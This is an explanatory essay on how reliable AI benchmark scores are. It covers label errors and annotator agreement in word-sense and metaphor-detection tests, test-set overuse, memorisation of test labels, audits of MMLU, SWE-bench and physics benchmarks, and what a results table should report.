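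Glite's list of senses merges such near-duplicates. Philippov and colleagues used it to regrade the same answers, counting two answers as a match if they belong to the same merged sense. The lexicographers' kappa rose to 0.740, and they were now unanimous on 63.1 percent of the items. On the 307 items that stayed in the test, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 66.1 to 87.0 percent.

Such a rise is partly automatic. Answers that matched before merging still match afterwards, and some that differed now match too, so merging can never lower accuracy. To find out how much of the rise was automatic, Philippov and colleagues merged each word's senses at random 1,000 times, always keeping the number and sizes of the groups the same as in Glite's list:

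| What rose | Rise with Glite's merging | Average rise with random merging |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographers' Fleiss' kappa | 0.203 | 0.093 |
| Accuracy of three language models | 19.2 to 21.8 points | 9.2 to 9.8 points |

None of the random mergings raised agreement or accuracy as much as Glite's merging did. A little under half of Glite's rise in each therefore comes from having fewer answers to choose between, and the rest from merging the senses that people and models confuse.

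Glite's list may inflate the results, since the company developed it for its own product. Philippov and colleagues say that they made it before this study and for another purpose. They also repeated the analysis with three public lists, including one by Lacerra and colleagues. On the 307 items, the three leading language models had an average accuracy of 66 percent with WordNet's own senses, 78 to 81 percent with the public lists, and 87 percent with Glite's. Merging senses therefore raised accuracy with all four lists, but most with Glite's.

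There may be no neutral way to choose between the lists. Kilgarriff (2008) argues in *I don't believe in word senses*, first published in 1997, that word senses exist only relative to a task. A language learner loses nothing if "evidence" has a single sense, but someone searching court records might want the legal sense kept separate. A score on merged senses therefore measures something different from a score on fine ones, and is not more accurate for being higher.

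### Comparing the models with the lexicographers

For a fair comparison with people, Philippov and colleagues did not score models and lexicographers against the final labels, which the lexicographers themselves had produced. They calculated Cohen's kappa for every pair on the 307 items and averaged it by type of pair:

| Pair | WordNet's senses | Glite's merged senses |
|---|---|---|
| Two lexicographers | 0.600 | 0.805 |
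| A lexicographer and a language model | 0.549 | 0.812 |
| Two language models | 0.788 | 0.932 |

On merged senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers about as well as the lexicographers agreed with each other. The difference was 0.007, with a 95 percent interval from −0.024 to 0.037. With the public lists, the models' agreement was slightly lower, by 0.010 to 0.044, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. For one of the public lists, WordNet Domains, the data were too noisy to rule out a difference large enough to matter.

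The models scored about 0.05 below the lexicographers on WordNet's own senses, a statistically significant gap. The choice of items probably exaggerates it. An item stayed in the test only if at least two lexicographers agreed on its sense, which raises their agreement with each other. The lexicographers gave three different answers on each of the 29 excluded items, and a model could have matched one of those answers. If the models had always done so, adding those items back would reduce the gap to about 0.02.

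The highlights probably raised the models' scores. They often included a sense that a language model had proposed, so a lexicographer drawn to that sense would agree with the models more often. A review without highlights would measure this effect, but Philippov and colleagues have not yet done one.

The highest figures in the table are for pairs of language models, which agreed with each other much more than with any lexicographer. This doesn't make the models more reliable, since they are trained on much of the same text and can easily make the same mistake. In a sentence about a 180-page "negotiation text", for example, all three models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion intended to produce an agreement, while all three lexicographers chose the business of negotiating.

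Shared mistakes also make it hard to tell how many errors remain in the 4,554 items that no lexicographer reviewed. Philippov and colleagues checked those labels against five families of language models that had not been used in the flagging. The answers from all five differed from the label on 16 items, and those from at least four did on 51. If all 51 labels were wrong, correcting them could move a score by about one point, more than the 0.7 points between GPT-5.5 and Gemini. But this check can't find a wrong label that the models also give. To find those, lexicographers would have to review a random sample of the unflagged items, which Philippov and colleagues say they plan to arrange.

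## Telling a real gain from a fit to the labels' errors

Li and colleagues warn that, once a detector has reached the agreement figure, "further improvement might lead to overfitting". *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) distinguishes two meanings of the word. A system overfits its training set if it does much better on the training items than on the test items. A rising test score can't be a sign of this, because fitting quirks that occur only in the training set doesn't raise the test score. Researchers overfit the test set if they adapt their designs to it in ways that raise the score but don't improve the system's performance on new data.

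A test score can rise without any improvement in detecting metaphor for three reasons. Researchers may test many versions of a system and choose the one that scores highest, the system may learn labelling habits found in both the training and the test data, or it may memorise the test labels.

### Picking the best of many versions

Suppose a team trains 20 equally good versions of a detector and publishes the one with the highest test score. The standard error of BasicBERT's F1 on VUA18 is roughly 0.4 points if we treat the words as independent. If each version's score varied independently by that much, the best of 20 would score about 0.7 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 1.0. Real versions share most of their mistakes, so the overestimate should be smaller.

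A lead that came from luck shrinks on a new test set. Choosing between versions does no harm if the team uses a separate development set, or if their scores differ by much more than luck could explain.

The best-known check comes from image recognition, where researchers had reused the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models stayed almost the same. Each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, so the better models tended to lose less. If reuse had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most time to adapt to the test.

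*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews this result and a similar one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and discusses why reusing the test set did so little damage. Similar models make similar mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance, and picking the highest scorer rewards luck less. Researchers who look only for improvements on the previous best model also learn less about the test set than they would in the worst case. Having many classes seems to help too.

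Metaphor detection lacks that last protection because it has two classes, and the VUA test set has only 27 text fragments. The image results are therefore only mildly reassuring for metaphor detection.

### Learning the annotators' habits

Training and test labels usually come from the same people, so a system that learns their labeling habits scores higher on the test. For example, the Amsterdam team had a rule that "for" and "of" are never metaphors. These two words make up 3.3 percent of the corpus, or about 1,450 of the VUA18 test items. Suppose BasicBERT now marks none of them as metaphors. If it instead judged them by meaning and marked 30 percent, it would have about 435 more false alarms, and its F1 would fall from 79.0 to 76.4. That 2.6-point drop would be larger than the gain from any recent improvement in detector design.

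Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, showed why an agreement figure can't rule out a fit to the labels' errors. Machine learning can tolerate low agreement if the disagreements look like random noise. But if they form a pattern, a system can learn it and get an inflated score, even when agreement is 0.8.

In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) found such patterns in three language datasets where a few people had written most of the examples. Models did better when the input included the writer's identity, and they often did worse on examples by people who had written none of the training examples. The writers' habits affected the wording of the examples as well as the labels.

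More recent evidence comes from Philippov and colleagues, who retrained word-sense systems on new labels. The original annotators seem to have chosen the first sense in WordNet too often. On 42D, a test by Maru and colleagues in which the first sense is never correct, retraining raised BEM's score by 23 points.

A system that learns the annotators' habits does no harm, and may even be desirable, if users want labels that follow the same convention. Someone extending the Amsterdam corpus, for instance, would want "for" left unmarked. The habits become a problem when researchers treat the score as a measure of how well the system understands metaphor.

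### Memorising published labels

A model may also have seen the test labels during training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways this can happen: copies of the benchmark's files on the web, blog posts and teaching materials that discuss its items, fine-tuning data made from similar questions, and deliberate inclusion. If a system that is right 60 percent of the time memorises a random tenth of the labels, its score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 64 percent.

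Rewording the questions can help detect memorisation. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each item with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the published item should do better on the original. Contamination usually had little effect on rankings. The method can miss a model that learned the answer from a differently worded discussion, since it may answer the paraphrase correctly too.

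Light contamination is also hard to detect. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), programs that predict whether a model has memorised an item were nearly perfect for heavily contaminated items but poor for lightly contaminated ones.

Wrong gold labels offer another check, because a system that has never seen them is unlikely to reproduce them unless the mistake is easy to make. Faulty tests served this purpose in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs in real software, where some tests require details that the problem description leaves out. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass such tests. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks.

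The evidence from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, is more reassuring. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched 5,984 MMLU questions with an earlier expert review, which had flagged 374 of them, or 6.25 percent, as faulty. On a difficulty scale where higher numbers mean that models answer correctly less often, the flagged questions averaged 1.86 and the others −0.10. If most models had memorised the answer key, the flagged questions should have been about as easy as the rest. A few models could still have memorised it without changing the average much.

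Philippov and colleagues make a similar argument about word senses. A model that had memorised the published labels should have lost credit when the lexicographers changed some of them, but GPT-5.5 gained far more than it lost. They call this "evidence, not proof", and for GPT-5.5 it is weak evidence because its own variants selected the labels for review, so a wrong label that it had memorised would never have reached the lexicographers. Claude Fable 5's similar gains are stronger evidence because it wasn't used to select the labels. But if both models learned from the same web pages, they may have memorised the same wrong labels.

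A model's confidence doesn't help to find errors it has memorised. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) points out that once a model has fitted a wrong label, it predicts that label with little error, so the label looks clean. Even after models had fitted at least 99 percent of their wrong labels, the paper's own method ranked a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one 94 to 96 percent of the time. The method needs the trained model and its labelled training examples, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

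Memorisation does little harm if a model was trained on the test sentences without their labels, or if it would have answered the memorised items correctly anyway. Rankings can also remain valid if all the competing models had similar exposure to the test data.

### Why the agreement figure is the wrong warning sign

A system can score above annotator agreement by giving the answer that most annotators would give. Such a score is therefore no evidence of lucky selection, learned habits or memorised labels.

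All three can also occur well below it. The rule about "for" and "of" raises the score of a detector with an F1 of 79, although two analysts with a kappa of 0.85 would reach 87 against each other. The system that memorised a tenth of its labels scored only 64 percent. A team can also pick the luckiest of 20 detectors whether the detectors are good or bad.

The warning is more defensible for systems near the true ceiling. Less real progress remains there, so luck and label quirks probably account for more of each new gain. But we can't tell from the agreement figure where that ceiling is.

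### A system that lost credit as the labels improved

Guzman-Olivares, Quijano-Sanchez and Liberatore (2025), in *SANDWiCH*, describe a word-sense system that uses BabelNet, a network of related meanings, to score each candidate sense by how well a whole group of neighbouring definitions fits the sentence. They reported a score of 89.0 on the standard test, seven points above ConSeC, the previous best system. They counted a match between BabelNet senses as correct, so this score isn't directly comparable with the ones below.

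Philippov and colleagues rescored SANDWiCH's answers on WordNet senses, using the same three sets of labels as for the other systems:

| System | Original labels | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWiCH | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |
| SANDWiCH's lead over ConSeC | 4.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 |

The other ten systems in the study scored higher after each correction, even the program that ignores the sentence and always picks the most frequent sense. Before the corrections, SANDWiCH scored higher than every other system, including GPT-5.5, but afterward it had lost nearly all of its lead over ConSeC.

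To see what a fall means, let w be the share of items whose label changes. Among those items, let r be the share on which the system gives the new label and g the share on which it gives the old one. The correction changes the score by

w(r − g).

Correcting labels can lower a system's score only if the system gives the discarded labels more often than their replacements. The second correction changed 211 of 4,861 labels, and SANDWiCH's score fell by 0.9 points, a net loss of about 44 items. This is unlikely to be chance, because 44 is about three standard errors even if SANDWiCH gave either the old or the new label on all 211 items. ConSeC gave the old label on 79 of them and the new one on 113. If SANDWiCH also gave one of the two on 192 items, it gave the old label about 118 times and the new one about 74 times.

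So SANDWiCH matched labels that experts later rejected more often than a comparable system did. There are several possible reasons:

- It may have seen test labels in training. Guzman-Olivares and colleagues write that they trained its first stage on SemCor "combined with datasets from Raganato et al.", which is the collection that contains the standard test. Elsewhere they say that they trained on SemCor and used one of the five test sets for development, so the phrase may refer only to that set. The first stage also just narrows the list to 30 candidate senses, and few words have more than 30, so a leak there would have had little direct effect on the final answers.
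- They may have chosen its design by test scores. They report comparisons of components and underlying language models on the test itself. Luck alone would add about a point, not seven, but choosing this way can also favour designs that reproduce the labels' regular errors. They did not simply take the highest score, since they kept a small language model at 89.0 when a larger one reached 89.1.
- It may have learned the habits of SemCor's annotators. ConSeC, ESCHER and BEM trained on SemCor too, however, and all three rose.
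- Converting between BabelNet and WordNet senses may have favoured some of the old labels. Fine sense distinctions can't be the whole explanation, because SANDWiCH also fell from 94.9 to 93.4 on Glite's merged senses.

The reversal suggests that part of SANDWiCH's advantage on the original test came from matching wrong labels. It doesn't prove that the system saw those labels, or that the rest of its advantage is spurious. There is also evidence of a real advance, because Guzman-Olivares and colleagues report 77.1 for SANDWiCH and 56.6 for ConSeC on 42D, a test with its own texts and labels. Errors in the standard test can't explain that lead, although 42D was already public when they built the system.

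### Tests for a real gain

The most general test is to score both systems on newly labelled items. For VUA18, a new team would label unused texts from the British National Corpus under the same manual. Systems would then no longer benefit from lucky selection, memorised labels or the original team's labelling habits. The new texts may be harder, as the new ImageNet images seem to have been, so researchers should check whether the leading system still scores higher than the other, rather than whether both scores fall.

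The next test is to rescore the old answers on corrected labels. The items stay the same, so any change in score comes from the label corrections. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong on average.

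Their finding about rankings is more conditional than the title suggests. On corrected ImageNet labels, the small model ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images were six percentage points higher. Larger models seemed to reproduce systematic label errors more closely. The word-sense corrections have since produced an actual reversal, with GPT-4o-mini overtaking ESCHER and BEM.

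If several people labelled each item, researchers can also split the items by whether the annotators agreed. A gain on items where everyone agreed is unlikely to come from individual annotators' habits, though it could come from a shared mistake. If the gain appears only on disputed items, the system may have learned either the majority view or the quirks of whoever settled the disputes. The Amsterdam corpus has only one final label per word, but it has a code for doubtful metaphors, which researchers could use to run a partial version of this test.

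Researchers can test for individual habits more directly by training on one group of annotators' labels and testing on a separate group's, as Geva and colleagues recommended. One analyst made the first labels for each Amsterdam excerpt, so this test would be possible if the team's records still show who labelled which excerpts. It would not reveal habits that the whole team shared, such as the rule about "for".

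Finally, the lead may be due to the choice of test items. To check this, researchers can compute a paired interval over items by scoring both systems on the same random samples of the test set and recording the difference each time.

### BasicBERT's half-point lead

BasicBERT leads MelBERT by 0.5 points on VUA18, with a p-value of 0.022. Li and colleagues calculated the p-value from ten pairs of training runs with different random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. Their test shows that BasicBERT would probably lead again on these sentences after retraining, but not that it would lead on other sentences.

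In *When +1% Is Not Enough*, Du (2025) studies the same kind of comparison with only three pairs of runs. On a set of news articles, one change to the training raised accuracy by 1.03 points on average. An ordinary t-test gave a p-value of 0.003, but a test that randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference gave 0.24. Three differences have only eight combinations of signs, and two of them (all positive and all negative) are as extreme as three gains, so the p-value can't fall much below 2/8, or 0.25. Du expects reasonable power from five pairs, but the lowest p-value five pairs allow is 2/32, or about 0.06, so getting below 0.05 takes at least six.

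BasicBERT's ten pairs are therefore enough for a test over seeds, but Du also keeps the test set fixed. Philippov and colleagues cite Du's paper for their paired intervals, although they resample test items instead. To resample test items for BasicBERT, researchers would need both detectors' answers for every test word and would resample whole text fragments.

Without those answers, we can still estimate how wide the interval would be. The published precision and recall imply that BasicBERT found about 104 more metaphors than MelBERT and raised about 74 more false alarms. Each detector made about 2,700 errors in total. The uncertainty depends on how many of those errors they share, because words that both get right or both get wrong add almost nothing to the difference:

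| Share of errors in common | Words on which they differ | Interval if words are independent | Interval if grouping doubles the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 2,716 | −0.3 to 1.3 | −1.2 to 2.2 |
| Two thirds | 1,811 | −0.2 to 1.2 | −0.9 to 1.9 |
| Four fifths | 1,086 | 0.0 to 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| Nine tenths | 543 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 1.2 |

Doubling is within the range Miller found for grouped test items. BasicBERT and MelBERT have similar designs and both use RoBERTa, so they may well share most of their errors. Even so, the lead is clearly above zero only if they share more than four fifths of their errors and grouping matters little. BasicBERT's 1.0-point lead on VUA20 is larger but not independent confirmation, because the VUA20 test words almost certainly come from the same 27 fragments.

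## What a benchmark score shows about ability

If BasicBERT's lead over MelBERT is real, BasicBERT is better at reproducing the Amsterdam team's labels. Whether it is better at understanding metaphor is a separate question. To get from "an F1 of 81 on the covered words of VUA18" to "the model understands metaphor", we have to assume that:

1. the gold labels are right
2. the test items are a fair sample of the ability
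3. a system needs the intended skill to score well on them
4. the result carries over to new text

Construct validity is how well a score supports a claim about the ability behind it. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4 percent of the benchmark papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured the intended ability, and 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. These percentages are approximate, because when two reviewers independently coded the same 46 papers, their chance-corrected agreement averaged only 0.52.

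### The four assumptions in metaphor detection

The labels are probably the most reliable part of the benchmark, because the Amsterdam analysts agreed so well. But they are correct only by the rules of MIPVU, under which the "in" of "in love" counts as a metaphor.

That makes the sample of items a bigger problem. Li and colleagues sorted the Amsterdam metaphors by part of speech in their 2024 study of challenging metaphors. Prepositions were the largest group, at more than a quarter, and the most common metaphorical nouns were "way", "thing" and "point".

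They then checked whether such metaphors cause trouble in practice. They gave several language systems five tasks, such as translating a sentence into Chinese or choosing a word's sense, using both metaphors from the corpus and literal uses. Accuracy differed by only one to three points, and the systems judged sentiment better on the metaphors. Each comparison used only 100 or 200 sentences of each type, so it could have missed a real gap of five points. Still, most of these metaphors are not especially hard for the systems. The literal use can even be harder. For example, when a sentence said that a woman "stumbled upon the root of a tree", a translation program wrote that she discovered it.

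A high score on these items is weak evidence that a detector can find novel metaphors, such as "nights over a hot typewriter". Novel metaphors are rare in ordinary text. If they made up two in every hundred gold metaphors, a detector that missed them all would lose only two points of recall. Li and colleagues found that detectors had lower recall on the corpus's novel metaphors than on its metaphors in general, although better models did better on both.

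They also collected metaphors whose senses RoBERTa confuses with other senses of the same word. MelBERT's recall was 14 points lower on these, but some drop was likely because MelBERT is built on RoBERTa. Many of these metaphors look mundane to a human reader, so they test what confuses the model rather than how it handles originality.

The third assumption, that a high score requires the intended skill, fails in part. Leong and colleagues ran simple programs alongside the competitors in the 2018 shared task. One used only the dictionary form of each word, so it could not distinguish "back" in "a sore back" from "back" in "going back". Its F1 was 58.1. On what are almost certainly the same test words, marking every word as a metaphor scores 30.4 and BasicBERT scores 73.3. A program can therefore get about two thirds of the way from 30.4 to 73.3 without using the rest of the sentence. Even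 a detector that does use it only has to label "headache" as a metaphor, without explaining that the project causes worry.

As for new text, the 2018 results vary widely by genre:

| Genre | Test fragments | Prevalence | F1, word-only program | F1, winning system | Winner's F1 if prevalence were 24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 4 | 24% | 71.5 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| News | 14 | 22% | 59.2 | 65.5 | about 67 |
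| Fiction | 3 | 14% | 45.7 | 56.9 | about 67 |
| Conversation | 6 | 10% | 46.6 | 55.3 | about 71 |

Most of the spread in scores between genres seems to come from how common metaphors are in each, although Leong and colleagues conclude that the genres differ in difficulty. The last column shows what the winner would score if every genre had the same share of metaphors as academic writing, with its recall and false-alarm rate in each genre unchanged. The gap between academic writing and conversation shrinks from 18 points to about three.

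Anyone who runs the detector on conversations still gets the low score, because metaphors are rarer there. More than half of the words it marked as metaphors in conversation were false alarms. The fiction score is weak evidence because it depends on three texts.

Another check is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) says that scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and should follow a different pattern from scores on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). VUA18 and the short sentences of MOH-X do badly on the first condition, because MelBERT scores far above Gemini 2.5 on VUA18 but below it on MOH-X. Two systems are too few for a correlation, but a reversal this large makes it hard to treat both scores as measures of one ability. MelBERT, unlike Gemini, had been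 trained on MIPVU's conventions.

### A weak system can look finished

BasicBERT scores 67.3 on uncovered words, and its overall score doesn't show how well it does on new metaphors or in conversation. A research team that took 0.8 as the ceiling would think BasicBERT could not improve on covered words, and might also stop working on uncovered words, new metaphors and conversation.

Tests for large models can also give too much credit, for instance by checking too little of an answer. In SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, a model must add a feature to existing software, and hidden tests then check the result. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Experienced software engineers judged 249 of them broken, and AI agents under human supervision judged 200 broken. The tests covered so little of the feature that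 an incomplete solution could pass in 9.4 percent of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1 percent according to the agents.

Most of the other faults should make a model fail, because in roughly a quarter of the tasks the tests demand details that the instructions leave out or contradict. Yet the best pass rate rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and 80.3 percent is more than the combined share of sound and lenient tasks. Models must have passed some of the unfair tasks by guessing the missing details or remembering them.

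### Strong systems that looked limited

Several teams have tried to repair popular tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions a re-annotated version of MMLU, the "Platinum" benchmarks (Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) and SWE-bench Verified. It adds that later audits found more defects in software tests.

In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions are faulty. Of the virology questions they checked, 57 percent were faulty, and one error was a suggestion to send the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

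Their evidence that the errors change rankings is weaker. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place in virology to joint first after the faulty questions were removed. But only about 43 sound questions remained, so one question separates joint first from fifth place. The "before" scores also come from a separate public evaluation, not from the same answers. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91 to 43 percent. Removing faulty questions could cause that drop only if at least 84 percent of the questions were faulty, far more than the share found in any subject, so something else must have differed between the two evaluations.

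SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least 59.4 percent of these were faulty. In one, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that uses another name fails.

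That makes at least 82 faulty problems among the 500. If no model could solve any of them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and progress in the best published score had slowed at 80.9 percent. Judged by the score alone, the models would have seemed to be reaching the limits of their ability. But the 80.9 percent probably includes undeserved passes as well. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning drew on the software's release notes to supply a detail missing from the description.

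OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after an audit of it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) is an attempt to fix the benchmark. Its own audit flagged 200 tasks, and 642 of the 731 remained after repairs and removals.

The largest corrections so far are in physics. Ansari and colleagues had faculty members and graduate researchers examine six tests. Of 308 cases first marked wrong, the experts traced 194 to the question or reference solution, 95 to the grading and 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution had √6P/18, which is the same quantity. Another question asked for an energy without stating which of two conventions to use, and the two answers differ by a factor of four.

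On the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3 to 78.7 after experts excluded 86 of the 202 questions as faulty. The experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. Dropping 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise 47.3 to 82.3, so the rise is only as convincing as the experts' reasons for excluding them. Nobody checked the questions on which the model's answers were marked correct, and some of those may have wrong reference solutions too.

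CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, gives better evidence. The experts kept 49 of its 50 questions and repaired 29 of them, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0 to 87.2. A repaired question may be somewhat easier than the original, since it states a convention that the model previously had to guess, but a physics test shouldn't be measuring that kind of guessing.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided old answer keys by collecting 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, but the new keys still contained errors. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have failed several problems that it had solved. When the specialists rechecked those problems, they found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched all the corrected ones. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

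Correcting labels doesn't always change results this much. *From Small to Large* (2026) used Claude Opus 5.5 to check the answer keys of 612 medical questions without seeing any model's answers, and it flagged 125. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and left their order unchanged, apart from breaking one tie. Errors that lower every model's score by about the same amount make the models look weaker but don't affect how they compare.

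The error rates of these audits are not comparable, because the teams chose what to check in different ways:

| Test | What the auditors checked | Faulty items | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700 questions, 100 per subject | 6.49% of the whole exam (estimate) | Rankings changed, but between separate evaluations |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 problems that o3 often failed | At least 59.4% | No corrected scores |
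| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks that an automatic filter flagged | 200 or 249 | No corrected scores |
| CMT-Benchmark | All 50 questions | 29 repaired, 1 removed | GPT-5.6-Sol up 26 points |
| Medical questions | 612, mostly ones on which models disagreed or failed | 125 | All models up 2 to 3 points |

The medical audit mixed in 60 questions that every model had answered correctly. The other audits could have taken this precaution with little extra work. An audit that looks only at failures can find undeserved failures but not undeserved passes, so it pushes scores upwards.

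Even with perfect labels, a score measures only the skill that the items require. Chandra and colleagues conclude that agents can now do concrete calculations across theoretical physics as well as world experts. But a physicist also has to build theories, pick good questions and turn these into calculations. The test begins after those steps, so they don't conclude that agents can do a physicist's whole job. Ansari and colleagues similarly report that their agents scored high on problems with known answers but did not fully solve any of the several open physics problems they tried.

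### Labels on which people may reasonably differ

Auditors assume that each item has a right answer, which is doubtful for some tasks. Whether a joke is offensive depends partly on who hears it, and James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label English hate speech.

Suppose that ten people label a post and four of them find it offensive. A majority vote sets the gold label to "not offensive" and discards the other four labels, even if those four people are the only members of the group that the post is about. One system estimates that 40 percent of readers would be offended, and another estimates 0 percent. Both predict "not offensive", so both get full credit. If we instead compare their estimates with all ten labels, the first system is exactly right and the second is off by 40 percentage points.

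When annotators disagree, there is a case for keeping all their labels. James cites Plank (2022) to argue that low agreement can come from real ambiguity or different interpretations rather than poor data, and suggests that in subjective tasks it may be better to preserve disagreement than to enforce one answer. Bean and colleagues likewise advise benchmark makers not to rely on a single combined label when the judgement is subjective.

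There is also a good case for using one adjudicated answer. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and users can predict and challenge these decisions only if the decisions follow a stated rule. If the claim is that a system applies the rule, the right label is the one careful reviewers reach under it, and an annotator who ignored the rule made a mistake. Keeping every label also keeps the careless ones, including those the same person would change two weeks later. With only three labels per post, any estimate of the share of readers who would take offence is little more than a guess.

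A benchmark that measures how well a system predicts readers' reactions needs many labels per item and a description of the annotators, while one that tests whether a system enforces a policy needs one careful label per item. Publishing the individual labels makes sense in both cases, because researchers can combine them later but cannot recover them from a single gold label.

Metaphor annotation under MIPVU is closer to the policy case. A manual defines what counts as a metaphor, so a single adjudicated label is reasonable as long as the dataset keeps the code that marks doubtful metaphors. Studying what ordinary readers experience as a metaphor would require a different dataset, labeled by many people who had never seen the manual.

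### What a results table should report

Bean and colleagues' checklist asks for the size of the test, an uncertainty estimate for every main score and an analysis of common errors. A test with human labels also needs the agreement between annotators, on the same scale as the score, and a coverage audit. For BasicBERT on VUA18, the entries would be:

| What to report | BasicBERT on VUA18 |
|---|---|
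| Claim under test | Reproduces MIPVU labels on British texts in four genres |
| Test set | 43,947 items from 27 text fragments |
| Prevalence of metaphor | About 15% |
| F1 (precision, recall) | 79.0 (79.5, 78.5) |
| Rough 95% interval for F1 | 78.2 to 79.8 if words are independent, 77.4 to 80.6 if grouping doubles the standard error |
| F1 from marking every word | About 25 |
| F1 from each word's usual training label | 54.5, on the version that also counts punctuation |
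| F1 on covered and uncovered words | 81.1 on 38,825 items, 67.3 on 5,122 items |
| Lead over the closest rival | 0.2 points over FrameBERT, with no significance test |
| Agreement between annotators | Mean Fleiss' kappa about 0.85 (four analysts per text, 6,659 words, before discussion) |
| Two analysts' F1 against each other at that kappa | About 87 |
| Accuracy of the final gold labels | Unknown |
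| F1 by genre | Not given |
| Recall on novel metaphors | Not given |

These entries support a narrower claim than "the model understands metaphor". In 27 fragments of British text, BasicBERT found 78.5 percent of the words that the Amsterdam team had marked, and the team had marked 79.5 percent of the words that BasicBERT picked out. The last two rows would take the least work to complete, because the corpus already records each text's genre and novelty ratings exist for its content words. Anyone with the detector's answers could fill them in without labelling new words.
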